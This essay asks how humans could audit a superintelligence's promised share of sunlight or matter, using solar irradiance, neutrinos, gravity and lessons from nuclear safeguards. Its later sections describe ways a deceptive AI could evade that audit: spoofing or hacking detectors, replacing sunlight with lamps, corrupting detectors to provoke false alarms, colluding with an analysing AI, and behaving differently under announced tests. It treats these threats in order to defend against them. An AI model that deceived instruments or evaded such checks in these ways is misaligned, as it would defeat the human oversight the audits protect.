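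The original team had considered background galaxies and thought they could explain only a few candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues argue that the team multiplied by the wrong number of stars. It used the 200,000 that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments close enough to contaminate the telescope's readings. But some stars were on that list only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright, so the calculation should start from all 5 million stars, which gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues do not trust that figure either, since other checks would have removed many such cases. Their reasoning still applies to any audit that picks out the strangest readings from a large sample, because that selection also picks out rare coincidences.

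This kind of confusion would hardly matter for a swarm around the Sun, which would fill much of the sky, but it matters a great deal when humanity's share is measured against a total that includes other galaxies. An AI could take a tenth of the starlight in a dusty spiral galaxy, and the extra infrared would be within the range that astronomers already attribute to dust. The light would also take millions of years to arrive, so humans would be auditing what the AI held millions of years earlier.

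### Counting neutrinos

Light is not the only thing that leaves the Sun. Fusion in its core turns four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus, and in the process two protons become neutrons and release two neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. Each helium nucleus also releases about 4.3 × 10^-12 joules. The Sun's output therefore implies

2 × 3.83 × 10^26 / 4.3 × 10^-12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^38

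neutrinos a second, or about 64 billion through every square centimetre at Earth (own calculation). Collectors cannot block them. Counting neutrinos measures the Sun's power however much of its light a swarm has taken.

*The luminosity constraint in the era of precision solar physics* (2020) sets out the two assumptions behind this inference. The first is that fusion always releases neutrinos, which particle physics requires. The second is that fusion supplies all the energy the Sun radiates, which holds very well for the Sun today but would be a less safe assumption if someone were altering the Sun.

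The Borexino collaboration (2018), in *Comprehensive measurement of pp-chain solar neutrinos with Borexino*, tested the relation between the Sun's neutrinos and its power using about 300 tonnes of liquid under a mountain in Italy. Occasionally a neutrino hits an electron and the liquid gives off a flash. From these flashes alone, the collaboration calculated the Sun's power as 3.89 × 10^26 watts, with an error of about 10%. The Sun's light gives 3.85 × 10^26 watts. Combining all the solar neutrino experiments reduces the error to about 6%. *Status of Direct Determination of Solar Neutrino Fluxes after Borexino* (2023) finds that the power calculated from neutrinos is 1.038 times the power measured from light, so the two agree within that error.

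JUNO, a 20,000-tonne detector in China, has improved one part of the calculation. Neutrinos change type on the way to Earth, and detectors are more sensitive to some types than others, so physicists need to know how often the change happens. JUNO measured this using antineutrinos from nuclear reactors. *After 60 years, here comes the Sun* (Cabrera, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 60 days of data improved on all earlier measurements combined by a factor of about 1.6.

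That has not let us measure the Sun's total power much more precisely. About 91.5% of solar neutrinos come from the first step of fusion, in which two protons join. These neutrinos have very little energy, and similar flashes from radioactive carbon in the detector liquid drown out their signal. Experiments have measured this part of the flow only to about 10%, while models of the Sun, which already assume the measured light output, predict it to 0.6%. Cabrera and colleagues argue that only a new kind of detector can close the gap. One proposal, to use the metal indium as the target, dates from 1976, but nobody has yet detected a solar neutrino with it.

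Neutrinos are better for detecting changes inside the Sun than for measuring its total energy output. The number produced by the decay of boron-8, the rarest of the well-measured kinds, varies with roughly the 24th power of the core's temperature, so a 0.1% fall in temperature would reduce it by 2.4% (own calculation). Neutrinos reach Earth in about eight minutes, whereas energy released in the core takes tens of thousands of years to reach the Sun's surface as light. *Solar Neutrino Flux Fluctuations Caused by Solar Gravity Modes* (2026) reports that ten years of JUNO data should reveal regular variations of 0.3% to 2.5% in another kind of neutrino, depending on how clean the detector is.

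An AI could not cool the core quickly. By Page's figures, the Sun would take about 16 million years to radiate away the heat it holds, so its centre responds very slowly to mirrors. Over a human lifetime, neutrino measurements would mainly confirm that the Sun was still producing as much energy as expected. They might also reveal a large unreported energy supply, since reactors that fused ordinary hydrogen into helium would release two neutrinos per helium nucleus, as the Sun does. Reactors running on deuterium and helium-3 would release almost none, because that fuel already contains the neutrons it needs.

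### Weighing the inner solar system

If the base is matter instead of energy, humans can use gravity. Earth's distance from the Sun, d, and the length of its year, P, depend on the total mass M inside its orbit:

GM = 4π²d³ / P²

where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. Page gives GM for the Sun with an error of about 7 parts in 100 billion. In terms of matter, that is 1.4 × 10^20 kg, or about 1/2,400 of Mercury. The Sun's mass in kilograms is much less certain, because physicists find G hard to measure. The error there is two parts in 100,000, which amounts to nearly seven Earths (own calculations). An agreement over matter should therefore state shares as fractions of the Sun's mass, and avoid kilograms.

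Earth's orbit shows how much matter lies inside it but almost nothing about how that matter is arranged. Newton proved that an evenly spread spherical shell pulls on everything outside it as though all its mass were at the centre. If an AI ground up Mercury and spread it evenly around the Sun, the length of Earth's year would barely change. Harry's simulated star lifting removes 5 × 10^19 kg of gas from the Sun each year, nearly 300 times what the Sun loses naturally. If that gas left the solar system, the loss would exceed the measurement error in the Sun's GM (the gravitational constant times its mass) within three years (own calculation). If the gas stayed in a symmetrical swarm inside Earth's orbit, its removal from the Sun could not be detected from the length of the year.

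Comparing the Sun's pull inside and outside the swarm would reveal the swarm's mass. Newton proved that an even spherical shell exerts no pull on anything inside it, so a probe orbiting close to the Sun would feel the Sun's mass without the swarm's. If the swarm contained all of Mercury, the values of GM measured inside and outside it would differ by one part in 6 million, some 2,400 times the present error. Analysts would have to correct carefully for the push of sunlight on the probe, which is strong so close to the Sun.

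If Mercury disappeared, the small, regular changes its gravity causes in other orbits would also stop. Mercury moves the Sun around a circle about 10 km in radius every 88 days (own calculation). Engineers measure the distance to spacecraft at Mars to about a metre, so they would notice when this motion stopped. Telescopes would already have shown that the planet was missing, but the gravity measurements would help show where its material had gone.

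Matter brought in from farther out would be even more obvious. If an AI slowly moved all of Jupiter's mass into a swarm inside Earth's orbit, the stronger pull would draw Earth inward and shorten the year by about 17 hours. A belt-shaped swarm, unlike a perfectly spherical one, would also make the planets' orbits slowly rotate.

None of this measures how much power an AI captures. A swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's light with panels as thick as Armstrong and Sandberg's would weigh 1.7 × 10^21 kg, about twelve times the mass equivalent of the error in GM. Statites weighing 1.5 grams per square metre could capture as much light with 6 × 10^17 kg, about 1/200 of that error. Energy that an AI stored as matter would be even harder to detect, because a swarm capturing 1% of the Sun's light would need about 100,000 years to store as much mass as the error (own calculations).

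### The limit of accounting

If humans measured the Sun's output to one part in 10,000, which is roughly what the best irradiance monitor achieves, the error would be 3.8 × 10^22 watts, about 220,000 times the sunlight that strikes Earth. If an AI took every watt that Earth receives, the total would change by one part in 2.2 billion, far too little to detect. The table gives the same comparison for the other methods, and the error each would cause in an entitlement to one billionth of the Sun's output, or 3.8 × 10^17 watts (own calculations).

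| Way of measuring the Sun's output | Error | Error as a multiple of Earth's sunlight | Error in a billionth share (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best irradiance reading, multiplied up | 0.011% | 250,000 | 4.4 × 10^13 |
| Difference between older and newer satellite values | 0.34% | 7.5 million | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| All neutrino experiments together | 6% | 130 million | 2.3 × 10^16 |
| Borexino alone | 10% | 220 million | 3.8 × 10^16 |

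These errors are tolerable for setting a percentage. With the best measurement, humans would be unsure of about 1/9,000 of the energy they were owed. That is over twice the world's energy use in 2019, but people receiving 20,000 times that energy use would have little reason to go to war over it. Even the neutrino measurement would be good enough to check whether a delivery was roughly right, and it would still work if the swarm had closed around the Sun. If the percentage were based on the power the AI captured, the error could be enormous, because beams could hide up to 95% of that power.

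Nuclear inspectors face this difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts plutonium by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it and what remains inside. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles about eight tonnes of it a year, and the agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. A 1% measurement error can therefore make the annual total wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors would catch 95% of thefts only if the missing amount were at least about 3.3 times that error, or some 260 kilograms (own calculations).

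Nuclear inspectors do not rely on the books alone, because real losses have gone unnoticed for months. In 2005 the operators of the THORP plant at Sellafield in England discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for months. The fuel contained about 160 kilograms of plutonium, all of which had stayed inside a sealed concrete cell. Inspectors also put seals on containers and cameras on the places where someone could remove material, so that they can detect a theft even if it doesn't show up in the total.

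Inspectors also calculate the plutonium balance more often. A month's plutonium is a twelfth of a year's, so a 1% error in it is less than one bomb's worth. More frequent accounts would not help with sunlight, because over a shorter period the amount Earth needs shrinks along with the total. An error of one part in 10,000 in the Sun's output would be 220,000 times Earth's portion, whether auditors measured it over an hour or a century. To protect that portion, auditors would have to monitor the light arriving at Earth, as inspectors monitor a particular tank.

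## Auditing an actor that can deceive the instruments

All the measurements described so far depend on instruments that report accurately. A superintelligence that broke an agreement might not need to hide its collectors if it could change what the telescopes and light meters reported. Engineers use the term spoofing for feeding an instrument a false signal to control its readings.

An audit is worth something only if a cheat would have trouble passing it. Suppose people think there is an even chance that the AI is keeping its word, and the instruments then show nothing wrong. If a cheating AI could produce the same clean result with probability s, the chance that it is honest becomes

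0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s)

If s is one in a thousand, people can be 99.9% confident. If it is one in ten, they can be 91% confident. If the AI built the detectors or runs the computers that store their data, s is close to 1 and their confidence stays at about 50%, however sensitive the detectors are (own calculations).

Nobody seems to have published a protocol for auditing a superintelligence's use of sunlight or matter. Existing research mostly concerns agreements between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), for example, concludes that states could probably verify many agreements on AI without speculative new technology. But states have roughly equal abilities, and their employees sometimes tell inspectors what they know. A superintelligence might have no employees, so its auditors would have to rely on physical evidence from instruments that people designed for other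 purposes.

### What is hardest to fake

| Evidence | What the AI would have to do to fake it | What a true reading shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data the AI supplies | Write down a different number | Only what the AI has claimed |
| Images from networked telescopes and satellites | Break into the instrument, or into the computers that process its pictures | Where large objects are |
| Daylight at the ground | Light the whole planet | Earth is getting most of its usual light |
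| Gravity | Move masses the size of planets | How much matter lies inside Earth's orbit |
| Solar neutrinos | Run enormous fusion reactors, or tamper with every detector | The Sun's core is still burning |

Inspectors sometimes accept figures from the party they are inspecting. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on operators to declare how much power their reactors produce, because its own power monitors would be intrusive and expensive. These declarations are still useful because a false one can conflict with another measurement. Humans should therefore ask the AI for detailed figures and treat them as claims to test.

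Images from networked instruments are already a weak defence. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes preparations to release a model at that level. An AI could also alter the scene without touching the camera. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) notes that satellites can spot a reactor by its heat, but that weather interferes and operators can mask or disperse the heat.

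Daylight is much harder to fake than instrument readings, because an AI would have to supply most of the light to convince eight billion people that the Sun was shining. A solar panel wired directly to a motor is a crude light meter with no software to hack. However, clouds change the light at the ground far more than the first stages of a Dyson swarm would, so daylight can confirm that most of humanity's share of sunlight is arriving but cannot give early warning of a loss.

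Gravity and neutrinos are even harder to fake. If the Sun's core stopped burning, an AI would need reactors fusing ordinary hydrogen at a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, or 3.8 × 10^22 watts, to imitate its neutrinos from 1.5 million km away (own calculation). A single detector would be easier to deceive, because a strong radioactive source beside it also emits neutrinos. A second detector far away would reveal the deception, because the source's signal fades quickly with distance.

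### What reactors teach

Physicists have practised this kind of monitoring on nuclear reactors. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, its fragments decay and release about six antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos. Nearly all of them pass through the reactor's walls. A few hit hydrogen nuclei in a nearby liquid or plastic detector, and each hit produces two flashes a fraction of a millisecond apart. The number of double flashes rises and falls with the reactor's power. In 1978, two Soviet physicists proposed using this for inspections. Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues (2025), in *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel*, call the particles "non-alterable", since an operator cannot change them without changing what happens in the core.

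In *Monitoring the Thermal Power of Nuclear Reactors* (2008), Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues describe a detector containing 0.64 tonnes of liquid, placed 24.5 metres from a reactor at San Onofre, California. It could detect a shutdown within five hours and track changes in power to 3% over a week. They emphasise that an inspecting agency could keep control of the detector and would not need the operator's figures.

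A larger experiment at the Kalinin power plant in Russia shows how closely an independent measurement can track reactor power. DANSS, a detector made of a cubic metre of plastic under a reactor, recorded more than 8 million antineutrinos in seven years. *Long term remote reactor power and fuel composition monitoring using antineutrinos* (Alekseev, Belov and colleagues, 2024) compared the detector's weekly power estimates with those from the plant's own instruments, and the difference varied by only 1.0%. The plant's instruments are accurate to about 0.8%.

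Those estimates track changes in power from a starting point the plant supplied, though. Predictions of how many antineutrinos a reactor should emit are uncertain by about 5%, so the team calibrated its estimates to the plant's own power figure for one month in late 2016. The plant also supplied the fuel data used to correct later readings. If it had overstated its power by 10% that month and kept doing so, the DANSS estimates would have matched the false figures for seven years. The measurement would still have revealed any later change in the size of the overstatement. Humans auditing a superintelligence would therefore need a baseline from before it had any reason or ability to falsify one. The satellite record provides one for sunlight, but it is safe only if people keep copies the AI can't edit.

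The detector must also be close to the reactor. At San Onofre, about 10^17 antineutrinos passed through each square metre every second. The 2019 review calculates that ruling out a small plutonium-producing reactor 1,000 km away within a year would take a detector with at least 335,000 tonnes of water. *Nu Tools* (Akindele, Bowden and colleagues, 2021), based on interviews with 41 experts, found that detectors of this kind could not monitor a reactor without its owner's cooperation. The inspection community saw no specific need for them at most reactors it already covers, though policy experts were interested in using them in future nuclear deals.

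The Sun is a better subject because it is more powerful. The flow of solar neutrinos through each square metre of Earth is only some 160 times weaker than that of antineutrinos at San Onofre (own calculation), and people can count them without the AI's permission. But solar neutrinos don't produce the double flash that makes an antineutrino easy to pick out. A reactor monitor can fit in a shipping container (the *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026) describes one 25 metres from a Brazilian reactor), while a solar neutrino detector needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of liquid deep underground. There will never be many of these detectors, which makes them easier for an AI to find and tamper with.

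### A counterfeit Sun

An AI with a single swarm at Mercury's orbit would have a strong reason to close the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth and use lamps instead, because the lamps would need only about a five-thousandth of the power that passes through the gap. The lamps could match the Sun's brightness, colours and seasonal changes. Observers on opposite sides of Earth could detect a simple lamp 1.5 million km away, because its positions against the stars would differ by half a degree, a hundred times the difference for the Sun (own calculation). But a display 27,000 km wide could send each place on Earth light from exactly the direction where the Sun should be.

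Gravity and neutrinos would not expose this trick, because the real Sun would still be burning inside the swarm. An easier test would be to watch Jupiter, which shines by reflected sunlight and would vanish from the night sky if the swarm closed. To prevent that, the AI would have to send Jupiter about 8 × 10^17 watts, nearly five times the sunlight that falls on Earth (own calculation), and also light every other planet, moon and comet that people watch. A spacecraft that flew past the lamps towards the Sun would show whether the swarm had closed, provided people built the spacecraft and could trust its signals.

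The AI might also replace the Sun openly. Whether it would still be keeping its promise depends on whether it promised that Earth would receive a certain amount and kind of light (a guarantee of outcome) or that the Sun's own light would reach Earth unobstructed (a guarantee of source).

If the promise was about the outcome, good lamps would satisfy it. Crops and oceans respond to light in the same way wherever it comes from, and people who buy electricity rarely care which power station produced it. Yudkowsky's version of the request, a hole in the shell so that Earth gets some sunlight "not transformed to infrared", names a method but is mainly about the outcome. An outcome guarantee would also protect people better in the very long run, because lamps could stay at today's brightness, whereas a promise to leave sunlight alone would eventually let Earth overheat as the Sun brightens.

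The first reason for a guarantee of source is that lamps create dependence. Such a guarantee also covers things nobody thought to write down, such as the ultraviolet light below 300 nanometres that the sample clause left out. Finally, it makes cheating harder to target. A distant collector dims everyone about equally, but a display that sends each place its own light could give full daylight to the towns with light meters and less to the forests and oceans.

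The sample clause contains both kinds of guarantee. Lamps could meet its limits on brightness and colour, but closing the swarm would break its ban on obstructing direct sunlight without human consent. Including both seems right, because as long as people can't force the AI to do anything, sunlight that needs no continuing effort from the AI is worth more to them than identical light that the AI must keep supplying. Their descendants could agree to lamps when the Sun becomes too bright.

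A loosely defined outcome can drift much further from what people meant. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that the AI scans everyone into software. After that, if the AI had promised only that people would experience daylight, simulated daylight would satisfy the promise. People living as software on the AI's machines could not audit anything, because every instrument they used would be part of those machines.

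### Who holds the detectors

A deceiver can fake a detector's reading even if nobody can fake the signal it measures. The San Onofre detector ran unattended for months, analysed its data on a local computer and sent the results out by telephone modem. This arrangement is convenient for inspectors who distrust a power company, but a superintelligence could exploit each of these steps to falsify the results.

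People could build a safer detector from parts they can inspect, keep it off every network, and read its display themselves. This is feasible for sunlight. The best irradiance monitors rely on an electric heater, a method that the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström was already using in 1893. A balloon can carry such an instrument above 99% of the air. People could take the readings to each other on paper. They should treat a missing reading as a possible breach, since otherwise an AI could hide a breach by breaking the instrument.

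Several groups should build detectors separately and calibrate them against standards that each group keeps for itself. If there is a chance q that the AI has corrupted any one detector, and a chance c that all of them share some flaw it can exploit, the chance that it controls all n detectors is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If an actor has a 10% chance of fooling each detector and the detectors share no flaw, its chance of fooling all of five detectors is one in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the detectors share a flaw, the chance of fooling them all stays at about 1% however many more people add (own calculations). Using different designs, suppliers and countries therefore matters more than adding detectors. The most likely shared flaw is in software or chips that an AI helped to design, so equipment built before the AI existed would be especially valuable.

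An AI could also corrupt a few detectors to raise false alarms until people stopped believing the working ones. Before the audit began, the groups would have to agree on how many detectors must report a loss before anyone acts. With five detectors, an AI that controlled one could block an alarm if all five had to report a loss, or raise a false one if a single report were enough. If three reports were required, it would have to corrupt three detectors to do either.

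Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record of where material has been "continuity of knowledge", and they find it very hard to recover once lost. Bernstein and colleagues' 2019 review considers a reactor that shuts down in its tenth month and restarts after inspectors have been locked out for some time. With a five-tonne antineutrino detector 20 metres away, the inspectors could determine within seven days, with 90% confidence, whether the operator had swapped the core. Solar instruments would have the same advantage, because after a break in custody people could build a new light meter and compare its readings with their old records, although they would not learn what had happened during the break.

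Some measurements are too complicated for people to interpret unaided. Double Chooz, a French experiment with identical detectors 400 metres and 1.05 km from a pair of reactors, looked for the faint antineutrino signal that fuel gives off after shutdown. The nearer detector recorded 30 candidate events a day, about 26 of them background. In the most useful energy range, the team found 106 ± 18 antineutrinos, against a prediction of 88. To find them, Abrahão and colleagues used a neural network that cut random coincidences by a factor of more than 400.

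A small neural network that people train themselves and run offline poses a modest risk. They can test it by adding artificial events to the data, without telling the analysts which ones, and seeing whether it finds them. Having a system as capable as the one under audit do the analysis would defeat the purpose, unless people had strong reasons to think the two would not collude. A promise that people can check with a voltmeter is therefore more valuable than the amount promised suggests. This favours promising people a minimum amount of sunlight rather than a percentage of the AI's captured power, which is far harder to measure.

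*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the safety report on OpenAI's leading model, which showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when testers were evaluating it. This is a reason to check continuously instead of on announced dates. Random checks would be better than announced ones but would still leave gaps. If inspectors took readings on a random 5% of days, an AI that cheated for 25 days would have a 28% chance of escaping notice (own calculation). With a five-day doubling time, a swarm could grow from undetectable to harmful in those 25 days.

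### The limits of distance

All of this applies to the Sun, whose light reaches Earth in about eight minutes. The nearest other star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, as *on eating the sun* points out. If an AI's industry there doubled every five days, it would need about nine months for the 55 doublings from a square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm around a star like the Sun. News of the first collectors would reach Earth about three and a half years after the last ones were in place (own calculation, assuming materials did not run short). Humans could learn that the AI had broken an agreement about Proxima, but too late to stop the construction.

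Reports from other galaxies would take millions or billions of years to arrive, and some would never arrive, because the universe's expansion means light can cover only 16.6 billion light-years. A probe moving at almost the speed of light uses up part of that limit on the way out, and its report uses up an equal part on the way back. Reports can therefore reach us only from within 8.3 billion light-years. That region holds an eighth of the reachable volume, so people could never receive a report from seven-eighths of the galaxies they could reach. A reply would have to cover the distance a third time, which is possible for only one reachable galaxy in 27 (own calculations).

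Even those fractions overstate how much we could keep auditing indefinitely. A probe arriving at a galaxy near the limit could send back one message, which would take almost forever to reach us. Nesov points out that galaxies bound together by gravity will still be able to communicate after trillions of years, because expansion does not pull them apart. For us, those are the Milky Way, Andromeda and their small neighbours, so an audit from here could continue indefinitely only within that group.

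Humans could not verify a promise of "one galaxy in a thousand, wherever the AI settles", because nobody could ever collect the totals. They would have to fix the division before the probes left, in a form that could be checked locally. One way is to divide the sky by direction, so that settlers can work out from the positions of distant galaxies which side of a boundary they are on. It would make sense to give each bound cluster to one side only, so that neither side depends on a neighbour's honesty.

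Drawing a boundary in space does not stop anyone from crossing it. Humans would have to send their own probes and defend what they reached, or rely on machines like Forethought's guards, which would travel with the AI's probes. If they relied on guards, the audit would take place before launch, when people checked that the guards would enforce the right rules. Without their own probes or guards there, humans could neither check nor enforce their share of a distant galaxy.

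### After detection

Arms control faced this problem long before AI. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a cheat unless the consequences would outweigh the gains. If cheating gains an AI g, detectors catch it with probability p, and being caught costs it R, it has a reason to comply when

p × R > g

Better detectors can raise the probability of detection, p, from 90% to nearly 100%, but if nobody can respond, R is zero and the improvement adds no deterrence.

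In his article the following year, Iklé distinguished measures that restore the balance from measures that punish. Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who gets caught ends up no worse off than before. He summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Against a superintelligence, even restoration might be impossible, since people could not take apart a swarm that the AI wanted to keep. But a patient AI would gain so little by not sparing Earth that a small credible threat would be enough to deter it, as long as humans could still make one.

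Other AIs might respond to a violation on humanity's behalf, but the history of treaties gives reason to doubt it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observes that countries rarely enforce a treaty when the breach doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations. An AI that lost nothing when Earth went dark might be equally indifferent. Roberts also finds that governments often prefer arguing about evidence to acting on it. An AI would not have to spoof every detector if it could give its rivals an excuse to doubt the readings.

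Detection would be most useful before the AI was dominant, when people could still cut off its chips and power or refuse to let it launch its first factories. Later, a warning would at least give them time to store food and move crops under their own lamps. If industry doubled every five days, they would have only weeks, so they would need to build shelters and lamps in advance.

An audit would also help if the AI meant to keep its word. Some collectors in a swarm of billions will fail to turn edge-on, and the swarm's operator could make mistakes about Earth's climate or the ozone layer. People with their own instruments could point out these errors, and an AI that wanted to comply would correct them without being threatened.
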